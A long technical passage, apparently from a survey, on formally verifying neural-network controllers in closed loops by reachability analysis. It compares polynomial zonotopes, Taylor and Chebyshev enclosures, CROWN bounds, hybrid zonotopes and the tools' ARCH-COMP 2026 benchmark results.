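1. Enclose the network's output, using a low-order polynomial for each neuron.
2. Stop if the enclosure avoids the unsafe set.
3. Otherwise, pick the neurons whose approximation should improve and raise the order of their polynomials.
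4. Repeat until the proof succeeds or the number of rounds reaches a limit, reusing expensive results from earlier rounds.

They compare several rules for picking neurons and propose a new one based on sensitivity, which measures how strongly a neuron influences the output. For layer k it is the matrix product

Sₖ = Dₖ · Dₖ₊₁ · … · D_K,

where each D contains the derivatives of one layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a linear layer these are the weights, and for an activation layer they are the slopes of the activation functions. The entry in row i and column j of Sₖ is the rate at which output j changes with the input of neuron i.

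Suppose two neurons feed the output directly. The first has an approximation error of ±0.1 and an output weight of 0.05, so it contributes ±0.005 to the output's error. The second has an approximation error of ±0.02 and a weight of 3, so it contributes ±0.06. Refining the first neuron, which has the larger approximation error, would remove at most 8 percent of the output's total error.

Sensitivity is only a guide because derivatives describe small changes. For example, a ReLU neuron has zero slope at a state where it is inactive, even if it is active elsewhere in the set. A poor choice wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong, since every approximation still has a proven error bound.

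Higher orders also need faster arithmetic. Take the one-dimensional set 1 + α + 2α² and the polynomial x + x². Multiplying out term by term gives ten generators, but many have the same exponent, and merging those leaves only four: 3α, 7α², 4α³ and 4α⁴. Finding and merging these duplicates takes most of the time in the straightforward method. Ladner and Althoff sort the exponents once and keep them sorted, so equal ones are always adjacent. They also give each approximation error a dependent factor rather than an independent one, so later layers can square it exactly. They report speedups of up to a thousand times over a naive approach.

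CORA's competition entry includes this refinement. In a control loop, however, the requirement usually concerns the plant's state, so the user has no unsafe set of torques or forces to use as a stopping test and needs another rule, such as a limit on the number of rounds. Refinement also cannot remove errors from the plant or from order reduction, so it makes sense only if the diagnosis identifies the network as a source of error.

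### Replacing Taylor expansions

If the set is wide, a higher order helps only with the right kind of polynomial. Xie and Alanwar use the same polynomial-zonotope algorithm to compare Taylor polynomials, which are fitted at one point, with Chebyshev polynomials, which are fitted over the whole interval.

The difference comes from singularities, the points in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite and which limit how far a Taylor series converges. The sigmoid's nearest ones to zero are ±πi. On [−4, 4], which extends past this distance, the Taylor terms at the ends of the interval grow by a factor of (4/π)² ≈ 1.62 for every two degrees. Xie and Alanwar measured these largest errors on that interval:

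| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid itself only ranges from 0.02 to 0.98 here, so the Taylor polynomials are useless.

Chebyshev approximations converge if the function has no singularity inside some ellipse around the interval. This ellipse can be as flat as necessary, so a singularity above or below the interval never prevents convergence. If w is half the interval's width and d is the singularity's height above its centre, each extra degree eventually divides the error by up to about

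d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

This is 2.06 for the sigmoid on [−4, 4] and 1.47 on [−8, 8]. A wider interval therefore needs a higher degree, but a high enough degree works for any interval. Xie and Alanwar prove that the required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width, whereas a Taylor polynomial of high degree cannot cover a half-width beyond d.

Taylor expansions have the smallest radius of convergence near sharp switches. Some controllers blend two modes with a gate σ(x/τ), where a smaller τ makes the transition steeper. The gate's nearest singularities are at ±πτi, so for τ = 0.25 an expansion centred on the switch has a radius of convergence of only 0.79. An expansion centred at a distance of 2 from the switch has a radius of 2.15. The enclosure is therefore most likely to fail near the switch, where the controller changes modes.

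#### Where the change helps

The Chebyshev method doesn't help with polynomial plants, because polynomial zonotopes can represent their steps without any expansion. In 280 paired runs on the Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators, the two methods gave identical results. It doesn't help with ReLU networks either. For sines, cosines and exponentials, which have no singularities, the Chebyshev method can cover at most about twice the width.

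For closed loops and other dynamic systems, Xie and Alanwar measured the largest initial set that each method could carry to the end of the time span. With fourth-degree polynomials, the ratios of the sets' widths were:

| System | Chebyshev width divided by Taylor width |
|---|---|
| TORA with sigmoid or tanh networks | 1.25–1.67 |
| Oscillator with damping 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with a sigmoid gate | 1.09–1.16 |
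| Pendulum | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control with a tanh network | 1.05 |
| Orbit under gravity | 1.02 |
| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | 1.00 |

These gains are much smaller than the sigmoid table suggests. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the error box mentioned earlier, which limits both methods. They also report that their first error bounds for the Taylor method were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors on the gates, and that tightening these bounds reduced some closed-loop ratios from 1.33–1.38 to 1.09–1.22.

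A modest gain can still change a result from unknown to verified. On the two oscillators with non-polynomial damping, the Taylor enclosure blew up at steps 17 and 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev method proved the requirement. Xie and Alanwar had chosen initial sets between the two methods' limits, so these cases don't show how often such a change happens.

The Taylor and Chebyshev methods both proved every requirement on the published TORA, cruise control and ReachNN instances that were tried, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits. For TORA with the sigmoid controller, the methods differed only once the initial set was about 46 times the published width. The Taylor method failed at about 76 times that width, even with the degree doubled to eight, and the Chebyshev method failed at about 102 times. But when the safety limit was close to the published one, the largest initial set that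 could be proved safe was the same for both methods, because the system's true motion would exceed the limit from any larger set.

Splitting the initial set is a reasonable alternative when the system has few state variables. On the oscillator with damping 1/(1 + x²), the Chebyshev method covered one initial set in a single run. The Taylor method needed three runs, a failed one on the whole set and then one on each of two pieces. For wider sets, both methods had to split, and the Taylor method needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many runs.

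Chebyshev polynomials may help CORA users less in the network than these comparisons suggest, because CORA's regression option also fits each activation function over the whole interval. For tanh on [0, 2], the error range is 0.041 wide for a quadratic through the Chebyshev points, compared with 0.127 for the Taylor quadratic and 0.034 for regression. Chebyshev polynomials are more promising for the plant if its equations contain fractions or sharp gates.

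#### What the proofs cover

Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to a discrete-time map, not to the plant's continuous motion. For the control loops, this map advances the plant by a fixed numerical formula, as a simulator does, and applies the network exactly. The proofs do not bound the difference between this calculation and the true motion. Extending them to the true motion at the sampling instants requires such a bound at every step, and covering the times in between requires an enclosure of the motion within each step. Existing methods provide both, and Xie and Alanwar expect the missing error to be far smaller than the approximation errors they measured. On the pendulum, their Taylor method handled initial sets 1.4 to 2.2 times larger than JuliaReach's integrator did, but JuliaReach proved the stronger, continuous-time claim.

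### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same control law and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The controller u = −1.5x from the splitting example needs two neurons that switch at zero. For all x ≥ −10, a network with a single neuron gives the same output:

u = 15 − 1.5 · max(0, x + 10).

This neuron never switches for states between −10 and 10, so the analysis is exact and the enclosure halves every period. Ordinary training evaluates outputs only at individual points, so it does not favor the second network.

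*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a training method that passes a zonotope of inputs through the network at each step and encloses the outputs. Ordinary training computes one gradient for each output, whereas this method computes a set of gradients, one for every possible output, and chooses them to point towards the centre of the output set. Each update therefore shrinks the output set as well as improving the network's answers. The zonotope calculations are fast enough for training because they use closed formulas for the approximation errors and run on many training examples at once.

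*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies set-based training to controllers. The usual way to make a controller robust is adversarial training, which searches for harmful inputs and trains on them. In the paper's experiments, adversarial training improved robustness only against the attack used in training, whereas set-based training produced controllers that a verifier could prove robust. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends the approach to barrier certificates, which are functions that separate the reachable states from the unsafe ones. It trains and verifies the certificates at the same time.

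#### The navigation benchmark

The 2026 competition includes a benchmark designed to measure this effect. A robot has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed ν, with

x′ = ν cos θ, y′ = ν sin θ, θ′ = u₁, ν′ = u₂.

The vehicle starts at rest with heading zero and both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1. After six seconds, it must be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates. It must never enter the square where both coordinates are between 1 and 2, which is on the direct path to the origin. The network updates both inputs every 0.2 seconds, so there are 30 control periods.

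Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output layer. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training, although Sasaki and colleagues call it "adversarial training".

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s, 640 pieces | 22.5 s, 25 pieces |
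| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |

CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, which it could verify only by splitting. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the robust controller. For the standard controller, it divided x into 40 parts and y into 16, even though both coordinates start with the same width. The tool immrax verified only the robust controller, in 32.6 seconds with 225 pieces, but it treated the network as acting continuously.

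The agreement between tools that use different methods is good evidence that the robust controller is easier to verify, but it comes from only one pair of networks on one task. The two controllers may also steer the robot along different paths, and a path with more clearance from the obstacle can be verified with a looser enclosure.

#### The cost in control performance

Sasaki and colleagues measure verification time but not how well the two controllers drive, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the controller that is faster to verify does worse on path length, speed or control effort. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* claims "competitive performance" for its networks, but the claim is about neural networks in general rather than controllers.

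Training that shrinks the controller's output set too strongly makes the controller respond too weakly, because a controller that ignores its input has the smallest output set. For the plant x⁺ = x + u, the controller u = −0.5x halves a deviation every period. If training reduces the gain from 0.5 to 0.1, the deviation shrinks by only 10 percent per period. This can also make the proof harder, because by the earlier formula for accumulated errors, the enclosure's radius settles at ten times the error per period instead of twice.

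A sensible test is to train several controllers, each with a different weight on the size of the output set, and compare their verification times, as well as their time to the goal and control effort in simulation. A retrained network is a new controller, so earlier proofs and simulations don't apply to it.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) use reachability differently in training. They start from a planned path and work backwards from the goal, computing a zonotope for each time step. From every state in one zonotope, some allowed input leads into the next despite disturbances. They then train the network to steer towards the centre of the next zonotope.

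These sets prove that a suitable input exists, but not that the network chooses it. Xu and colleagues therefore add conformal prediction, which uses test runs to bound the probability that a new run fails. This statistical guarantee does not replace a reachability proof, which covers every run.

### Proving a weaker claim

If the verifier still cannot prove the full requirement, a proof for a smaller initial set or a shorter time span may be useful. A report should list that proof separately and keep the original requirement marked as unknown.

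Small reductions in each dimension multiply into a large reduction in volume. CORA's proof for the CartPole benchmark shrinks each of the four initial ranges to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves 2.6 percent of the original volume. A report should therefore give the ranges rather than only call the initial set "reduced".

Splitting the initial set often gives a more useful partial claim than shrinking it towards its centre. If 61 of 64 pieces pass, the proof covers those 61 and the report can list the other three as unknown. The operator can then check the state before each start and let the controller take over only if the state lies in a verified piece.

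Proving the requirement over a shorter time span leaves the rest of the run unverified. If the pendulum proof reaches only 0.8 seconds, the angle might still leave its range in the last 0.2 seconds. But a short proof can cover runs of any length if the requirement, the plant, the controller and the disturbance bounds don't change over time. All sets up to the end of some control period must be safe, and the set at that moment must lie inside the initial set, so that the same proof applies again from there.

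## Other tools and set representations for the same task

CORA is one of several tools that can verify neural control loops. The alternatives in this section use Taylor models, linear bounds, moving boxes or polytopes, and hybrid zonotopes. The set representation determines which networks and plants a tool can handle and where its errors build up.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f on a box consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box. In a control loop, x is the initial state and f(x) is the state at a later time. Evaluating p at one initial state and adding I then gives a small enclosure of the later state for that run alone.

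Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, call this a functional over-approximation, as opposed to a method that only bounds the range of the states. They put Verisig 2.0 and POLAR in the first group, and CORA, JuliaReach and NNV in the second. This grouping seems too strict for CORA, because its polynomial zonotopes keep the factors of the initial set through the loop until an order reduction replaces them.

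#### Enclosing the plant's motion

The state at time t equals the initial state x₀ plus the integral of the plant's derivative up to t. Adding, multiplying or integrating Taylor models gives Taylor models again, so a program can insert a guess for the motion into this integral and use the result as the next guess. For x′ = x² and the first guess x(t) = x₀, two rounds give

x₀ + x₀²t + x₀³t² + x₀⁴t³/3.

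The first three terms agree with the exact solution, and the interval must cover the rest. The program finds this interval by guessing one and checking that another round maps it into itself, much as CORA does with the linearization error. Unlike linearization, this method keeps the nonlinear dependence on x₀ in the polynomial.

JuliaReach's plant analysis uses polynomials in time whose coefficients are polynomials in the state. Schilling and colleagues give the example (2x − 0.5x²)t + x, which becomes 3x − 0.5x² at t = 1. The user sets one maximum degree for time, another for the state, and an error tolerance. The network analysis uses zonotopes, so JuliaReach has to replace the 0.5x² term with an interval before the state set enters the network (see the structured zonotopes in "Joining plant and controller over many control periods"). To falsify a requirement, JuliaReach picks a single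 initial state and encloses its run.

#### Passing a Taylor model through the network

Verisig 2.0 and POLAR avoid this conversion by passing the Taylor model through the network layer by layer, so the control input also becomes a polynomial in the initial state. Earlier tools such as Sherlock and ReachNN fitted one polynomial to the whole network by sampling its inputs. According to *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), this approach does not scale beyond a few input dimensions.

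The polynomial always has one variable per initial state, however many neurons the network has. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of variables, and a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 210 terms in six variables and 1,820 in twelve. The tool needs one polynomial for each state and each neuron.

The interval, also called the remainder, bounds everything the polynomial leaves out. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and we square the Taylor model 1 + 0.5x + [−0.1, 0.1]. The polynomial becomes 1 + x + 0.25x². The remainder grows to [−0.31, 0.31], because it must cover both the old remainder multiplied by 2(1 + 0.5x), which is at most 3, and the old remainder squared. If the maximum degree is 1, the term 0.25x² also moves into the remainder, which becomes [−0.31, 0.56]. Unlike errors stored as zonotope generators, errors in the remainder can no longer cancel in later steps.

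Verisig 2.0 succeeds Verisig, which turned a sigmoid network into a hybrid automaton. The new version expands each activation function in a Taylor series, so the function must be differentiable, which excludes ReLU. Huang and colleagues, who develop the competing tool POLAR, report that the Taylor remainder grows rapidly from layer to layer. In the worst case the remainder dominates, and the method is no better than interval arithmetic.

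The first of POLAR's two changes is to allow Bernstein polynomials as well as Taylor expansions. A Bernstein polynomial of order k combines the function's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points, so the function only has to be continuous. The polynomial never lies below a convex function such as ReLU, and for ReLU the gap is largest at the kink. Huang and colleagues lower the polynomial by half this maximum gap and use the same amount as the error bound.

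On [−1, 1], the first-order version is the line from the DeepZ verifier, with an error of ±0.25. The second-order version has the same shape as CORA's closed-form quadratic, 0.25(x + 1)², with an error of ±0.125. The error shrinks slowly at higher orders, and is still ±0.062 at order 10, because a smooth polynomial cannot match a kink exactly.

The second change in POLAR is to keep the weight matrices in symbolic form and apply their product to the original interval, which avoids the extra error from storing each layer's result as a box. Suppose two neurons have errors a and b, each up to r in size, and every layer computes the sum and difference of its two inputs. Boxes give ±2r for both outputs after one layer and ±4r after two, although the true errors after two layers are 2a and 2b, which are at most 2r in size. After ten layers, boxes give ±1,024r, while POLAR gives the true bound of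 ±32r. The gain will differ in real networks, which have activation functions between the matrices. The newer POLAR-Express processes the neurons of a layer in parallel and handles ReLU more efficiently.

### Linear bounds and parallel splitting

CROWN, the verifier inside Reach-LP, encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. It starts at the output and works backwards. For an upper bound, it does the following:

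1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last layer.
2. Replace each neuron with a positive weight by a line above its activation function, and each neuron with a negative weight by a line below it.
3. Express each neuron's input through the neurons of the layer before.
4. Repeat items 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

The lines in item 2 depend on the range of the neuron's input, which CROWN finds by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, compare the time for one backward pass to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

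For a ReLU neuron that can switch, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The best α depends on which quantity we want to bound. Take again the plant x⁺ = x + u with u = −1.5 max(0, x) + 1.5 max(0, −x) and x in [−1, 1]. The upper bound on u uses αx for the first neuron and 0.5 − 0.5x for the second, which gives

x + u ≤ (0.25 − 1.5α)x + 0.75.

With α = 1/2, the upper bound on the next state is 1.25, which gives the same growing enclosure as zonotopes with linear approximations did earlier. With α = 1/6, the x cancels and the bound is 0.75, so the enclosure shrinks in every period. α-CROWN searches for good values of α automatically.

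α,β-CROWN can bound the plant and the network together because it accepts any function composed of supported operations, which include products, quotients, exponentials, sines and the usual activation functions. For a discrete-time plant, Li and colleagues use it to bound the whole closed loop in one pass at each time step.

A continuous-time plant also requires an integrator. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's bounds with Taylor models of the plant, uses the library Flow* for this. According to Sasaki and colleagues, a paper detailing the algorithm is still in preparation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes one way to combine CROWN's bounds with Taylor models. The method requires CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that the network's output is again a Taylor model. Because CROWN needs a box as its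 input set, the method treats the Taylor model's own variables, which range over a box, as the network's inputs. Quadratic terms cannot pass through in this form, so the method first encloses them in an interval.

CROWN-Reach splits the initial set when the bounds are too loose. It computes the network bounds on a graphics processor and the Taylor models on several processor cores. α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. It can choose which input to split by multiplying each input's width by the size of its slope in the linear bound, then halving the input with the largest product. These products all have the unit of the quantity being bounded, so they can be compared even when some inputs are in metres and others in radians.

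### Moving boxes and polytopes

The tool immrax bounds the reachable set by computing a single trajectory of a larger "embedding system" instead of a sequence of set operations. For boxes, the embedding system has two states for each plant state, the lower and upper ends of its range. The lower end moves at the smallest rate the plant allows anywhere on the corresponding face of the box, and the upper end moves at the largest rate on the opposite face, so trajectories that start in the box stay inside it as it moves. CROWN bounds the network's output by linear functions of the state, so the computation can account for the controller counteracting part of the plant's motion.

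This takes little computation, but the wrapping effect described earlier enlarges the boxes. For the oscillator x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁, a square becomes about 535 times wider in one rotation. The second algorithm in immrax uses polytopes instead. It linearises the system around one central trajectory and uses the linear part to rotate and shear the polytopes' faces. This adds no error for the oscillator. For a nonlinear loop, the faces must also move outwards to cover the linearisation error.

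The trajectory comes from a numerical solver, so a strict proof would also have to bound the solver's error. The assumption of continuous feedback is a larger limitation ("What a verified result guarantees" discusses its effect). The whole computation is differentiable, so training can use the enclosure.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Splitting produces many separate sets. A hybrid zonotope can store all of them as one set by adding factors that can only take two values. It contains the points

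c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξₚgₚ + b₁h₁ + … + b_q h_q,

where each ξ lies between −1 and 1, each b is either −1 or 1, and all factors together satisfy a system of linear equations. With c = 0, g₁ = 0.2, h₁ = 1 and no equations, the set consists of the two intervals [−1.2, −0.8] and [0.8, 1.2]. Fixing all binary factors leaves a constrained zonotope, so q binary factors describe a union of up to 2^q constrained zonotopes.

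#### Representing a ReLU network exactly

On [−1, 1], the graph of ReLU consists of the segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Every point on it has the form

λ₁(−1, 0) + λ₂(0, 0) + λ₃(1, 1),

where the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. These conditions alone describe the whole triangle between the three corners. A binary factor that forces either λ₁ or λ₃ to be zero leaves exactly the two segments. Dropping this factor gives back the triangle relaxation that Zhang and Xu use.

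For each neuron that can switch, the most compact form adds only one binary factor to the continuous factors and equations of that relaxation. The ten-neuron controller from the section on linear plants therefore needs at most 10 binary factors per step instead of up to 1,024 separate sets.

Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, apply this to closed loops. They build a set of all pairs (x, u) that the network can produce and a set of all triples (x, u, x⁺) that the plant allows. Intersecting the two and removing u gives all pairs (x, x⁺) of the closed loop. At each time step, the method intersects this set with the current states and keeps the x⁺ part. Because every x stays paired with its own successor, the step loses no dependency. The method must check at every step that the current states lie inside the region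 for which the user built the sets.

#### Enclosing a nonlinear plant

Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they can enclose a curve but not represent it exactly. We can cover a sine curve with straight segments and widen each segment by a proven error bound. With 20 segments between −4 and 4, the error is at most 0.02. The same method would need a six-dimensional grid for a function of six variables. Siefert and colleagues avoid this by decomposing the plant into functions of one or two variables. In their pendulum model, the next velocity contains x₂ cos(x₁). They introduce one new variable for the cosine and another for its product with x₂, enclose each relation separately and intersect the results.

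Products can be broken down further, since

xy = ¼ [(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

Now only two parabolas need segments. Segmenting them took 34 binary factors at the finest resolution Siefert and colleagues compared, while a grid over x and y took 122. They show that the memory needed to describe the plant grows polynomially with the number of states if a suitable decomposition is available. Most formulas built from arithmetic and standard functions have one.

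The plant model must be in discrete time. Siefert and colleagues discretise the pendulum in steps of 0.1 seconds and add a bound on the discretisation error, so the proof covers the true motion only at the sampling instants. The bound is ±0.26 for the velocity because it must hold for every velocity up to 8 and every torque up to 20. It stays this large even when the controller has brought the pendulum almost to rest, whereas CORA computes a new error bound in every time step.

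Logical rules cause no approximation error. For example, the relation "c = a or b" is a set of four points in three dimensions. This suits controllers such as VerticalCAS, because one set can hold the states under several possible advisories at once. Siefert and colleagues use this benchmark to show that their method does not need the simplifications other tools make.

#### Why the check becomes a mixed-integer problem

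Computing the next set is fast because it mostly consists of joining matrices. It took 5 milliseconds in the pendulum example with 20 hidden neurons. But each step adds 184 continuous factors, 63 binary factors and 119 equations, so 15 steps without reduction would produce 945 binary factors.

We can't tell directly from these numbers which points the set contains. To check whether it touches an obstacle, we have to find factor values that satisfy all the equations and give a point inside the obstacle. For a constrained zonotope, this is a linear program. With binary factors it becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which in the worst case takes time exponential in the number of binary factors, even though the representation avoids exponential growth while computing the sets. Solvers can often rule out many combinations of binary values at once, but this isn't guaranteed.

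Order reduction is difficult for the same reason. Siefert and colleagues replaced the pendulum's set with a simpler, larger one every three steps, and each replacement took 49 seconds on average. Drawing the sets took about two hours, while computing their bounds along the coordinate axes took 34 seconds.

Hybrid zonotopes are most attractive for wide initial sets that other methods would have to split. Siefert and colleagues tested their hybrid zonotope method on a pendulum whose initial angle could be anything from 0 to 1 radian. It handled the whole set at once without diverging, although it took 40 minutes, and they found no settings that let CORA, JuliaReach, NNV or POLAR do the same. They note that splitting the set would help these tools too, and NNV succeeded with 160 pieces.

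#### Networks with memory and backward analysis

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state from one step to the next, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. One way to analyse such a network is to unroll it into a large feed-forward network with a copy of each layer for every time step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, from March 2026, instead represents the hidden states as hybrid zonotopes and propagates them from step to step. All sets share the factors of the initial state, so the method only combines hidden states from the same run.

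The result for step t is the set of all pairs of an initial state and the state it leads to. To get the reachable states, we restrict the first state in each pair to the initial set and keep the second. To get the backward reachable set, we restrict the second state to an obstacle and keep the first. This set contains the initial states from which the system hits the obstacle at step t. Both sets are exact if every switching neuron has its binary factor. Any initial state in the backward set then starts a violating run, so we can falsify a requirement without random simulations. If the backward set is only an enclosure, it still proves safety when it does not intersect the initial set, but if they overlap, the result is "unknown".

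Proving safety usually takes less computation with forward analysis because it starts from the small initial set. Backward analysis must first cover every state from which a violating run might start, often the whole region of interest.

The user can limit the number of binary factors. The method ranks all switching neurons by the area of the triangle that would replace their graph, which is ½|l|u for an input range [l, u]. The area is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 0.05 for [−0.1, 1]. The highest-ranked neurons get binary factors and the others get triangles. A higher limit never makes the enclosure larger. The ranking is a heuristic because it ignores how strongly a neuron affects the output.

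The experiments are small. In the main one, a recurrent network with four units models two carts connected by springs and dampers, and another with eight units controls them. Nine neurons could switch by the fifth step, so nine binary factors made the analysis exact. Because the plant is itself a trained network, the proof applies to the real carts only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the carts.

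### Properties of the methods

The table lists what each method accepts, where it is exact and what most affects its computing time. "Switching neurons" are ReLU neurons whose input range includes both negative and positive values.

| Method | Activation functions | Plants | Exact | Approximate | Main driver of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig 2.0 | Differentiable | Nonlinear, continuous time | Polynomial terms up to the maximum degree | Activation functions, higher-degree terms, plant's motion | Number of polynomial terms |
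| POLAR | Continuous | Nonlinear, continuous or discrete time | As above, and old remainders under weight matrices | As above | Number of polynomial terms |
| JuliaReach | Continuous | Nonlinear, continuous time | Affine layers of the network | Activation functions, plant's motion, nonlinear terms at the network's input | Control periods and pieces of the initial set |
| CROWN-Reach | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and custom operations | Nonlinear, continuous time | Affine layers of the network | Activation functions, plant's motion | Pieces of the initial set |
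| immrax | Those that CROWN supports | Nonlinear, with continuous feedback | Linear motion, if the faces turn with the flow | Network, nonlinear motion, shape of the set | Pieces of the initial set |
| Hybrid zonotopes | ReLU; others through segments | Nonlinear or logical, discrete time | ReLU, linear maps, logical rules | Curved functions, order reduction | Binary factors, in reduction and checking |
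| Hybrid zonotopes for recurrent networks | ReLU; others through segments | Recurrent network in place of the plant | Neurons with a binary factor | Remaining switching neurons | Switching neurons over all time steps |

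## How accurate and how fast the tools are on shared benchmarks

Each year, the developers of several of these tools run them on a shared set of neural control loops in one category of ARCH-COMP, a competition at a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. In 2026, the category's eighth year, four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Sasaki and colleagues report the tools' results on 12 benchmarks.

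### How the competition works

All tools run on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes the automated system that runs them. Each team submits its tool with the scripts that run it and a Dockerfile that sets up the software it needs.

Running the tools on the same hardware makes their times more comparable, but the comparison still isn't fully fair. The teams tune their own settings for each benchmark, and the times exclude the hours spent tuning. The tools are also written in different programming languages, some faster than others. The server's published specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can use one. The organisers don't want to rank the tools, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

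The competition records the verdict and the computing time but not the size of the enclosure, so readers can judge accuracy only indirectly, by whether the enclosure was tight enough for a proof.

### The 2026 results

The table gives computing times in seconds. Unless a remark says otherwise, each time is for a successful proof. The table omits VerticalCAS and the navigation task, whose results appear in earlier sections. It also omits immrax, which analyses a different version of each loop ("What a verified result guarantees").

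| Benchmark | States (uncertain at the start) | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 (4) | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 (4) | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 4 (4) | 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4 (4) | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 (4) | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
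| Single pendulum | 2 (2) | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 (4) | 20 | Unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 4 (4) | 20 | Falsified, 5.6 | Falsified, 1.2 | Falsified, 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 (6) | 20 | Falsified, 6.8 | Falsified, 6.1 | Falsified, 1.9 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 (6) | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 (6) | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | Unknown |
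| Spacecraft docking | 4 (4) | 40 | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| CartPole | 4 (4) | 500 | 227.2, smaller initial set | Unknown | – |

CORA verified 14 of the 23 instances on its full list, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. The 14 include CartPole, which CORA verified only for an initial set with 40 percent of the required radius in each dimension. CROWN-Reach verified 14 of its 22 instances, falsified 7 and left 1 unknown. The unknown instance is listed as "Balancing", presumably CartPole. JuliaReach verified 11 of its 17 instances, falsified 4 and left 2 unknown.

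These totals are a poor basis for comparing the tools. Eight of the instances for both CORA and CROWN-Reach are small variants of VerticalCAS, and the teams can leave out benchmarks they do not solve. JuliaReach's list, for example, omits the standard navigation controller, which the tool could not verify.

Whenever two of these three tools reach a verdict on the same instance, they agree. They enclose the plant and the network in considerably different ways, so a shared error is unlikely. All three prove that the attitude control requirement holds, which clears up a confusing line in the benchmark's description that gives the aim as showing that it does not.

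No tool is fastest on every benchmark. JuliaReach takes a tenth of a second for two of the TORA controllers but over a minute for the third, where it splits the initial set into 240 pieces. The easy benchmarks differ in what they test. In adaptive cruise control, the only nonlinear term in the plant is air drag, with a coefficient of 0.0001. The initial speeds are within 0.1 of the middle of their range, so the linearization error at the start is about a millionth. This benchmark therefore tests the network enclosure and the handover between network and plant, but hardly tests the nonlinear plant analysis.

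Different tools' proofs of the same instance can cover slightly different cases. The unicycle has a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration. JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run. This difference hardly matters for such a small disturbance, but it could for a larger one.

### The quadrotor

The quadrotor must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, over a five-second horizon. Its three position coordinates and three velocity components can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA verifies this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach takes 104 times as long because it divides the initial set into 1,024 pieces.

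JuliaReach proves the requirement only if each of the six initial ranges is reduced to [−0.004, 0.004], one percent of its original width. This leaves a trillionth of the initial set's volume. The results list JuliaReach as "unknown" with a time of 9.5 seconds, which matches the time for this smaller proof.

The smaller set is probably so much easier because its enclosure starts only 0.008 wide, so it can grow fifteenfold and still fit in the goal range for the altitude, which is 0.12 wide. The larger set's enclosure starts 0.8 wide and must shrink almost sevenfold, so the analysis has to account for how the controller corrects each deviation. JuliaReach's weaker link between state and control input is probably the main reason its results differ, although the tools also differ in other ways.

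The plant is easier to verify than its 12 states suggest. Six of them start at exactly zero, and one of these, the yaw rate, stays at zero because the model has no yaw torque and equal moments of inertia about the other two axes. The three positions don't appear on the right-hand side of any equation, so they affect the motion only through the network. CROWN-Reach nevertheless splits the positions more finely than the other states, which suggests that its bounds on the network were the bottleneck.

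### The double pendulum

For the less robust controller, all four states start between 1.0 and 1.3 and must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. CORA returns "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both verify the property by splitting the set of starting states, into 225 and 72 pieces respectively. CROWN-Reach takes an average of 0.3 seconds per piece, and JuliaReach takes 11.5.

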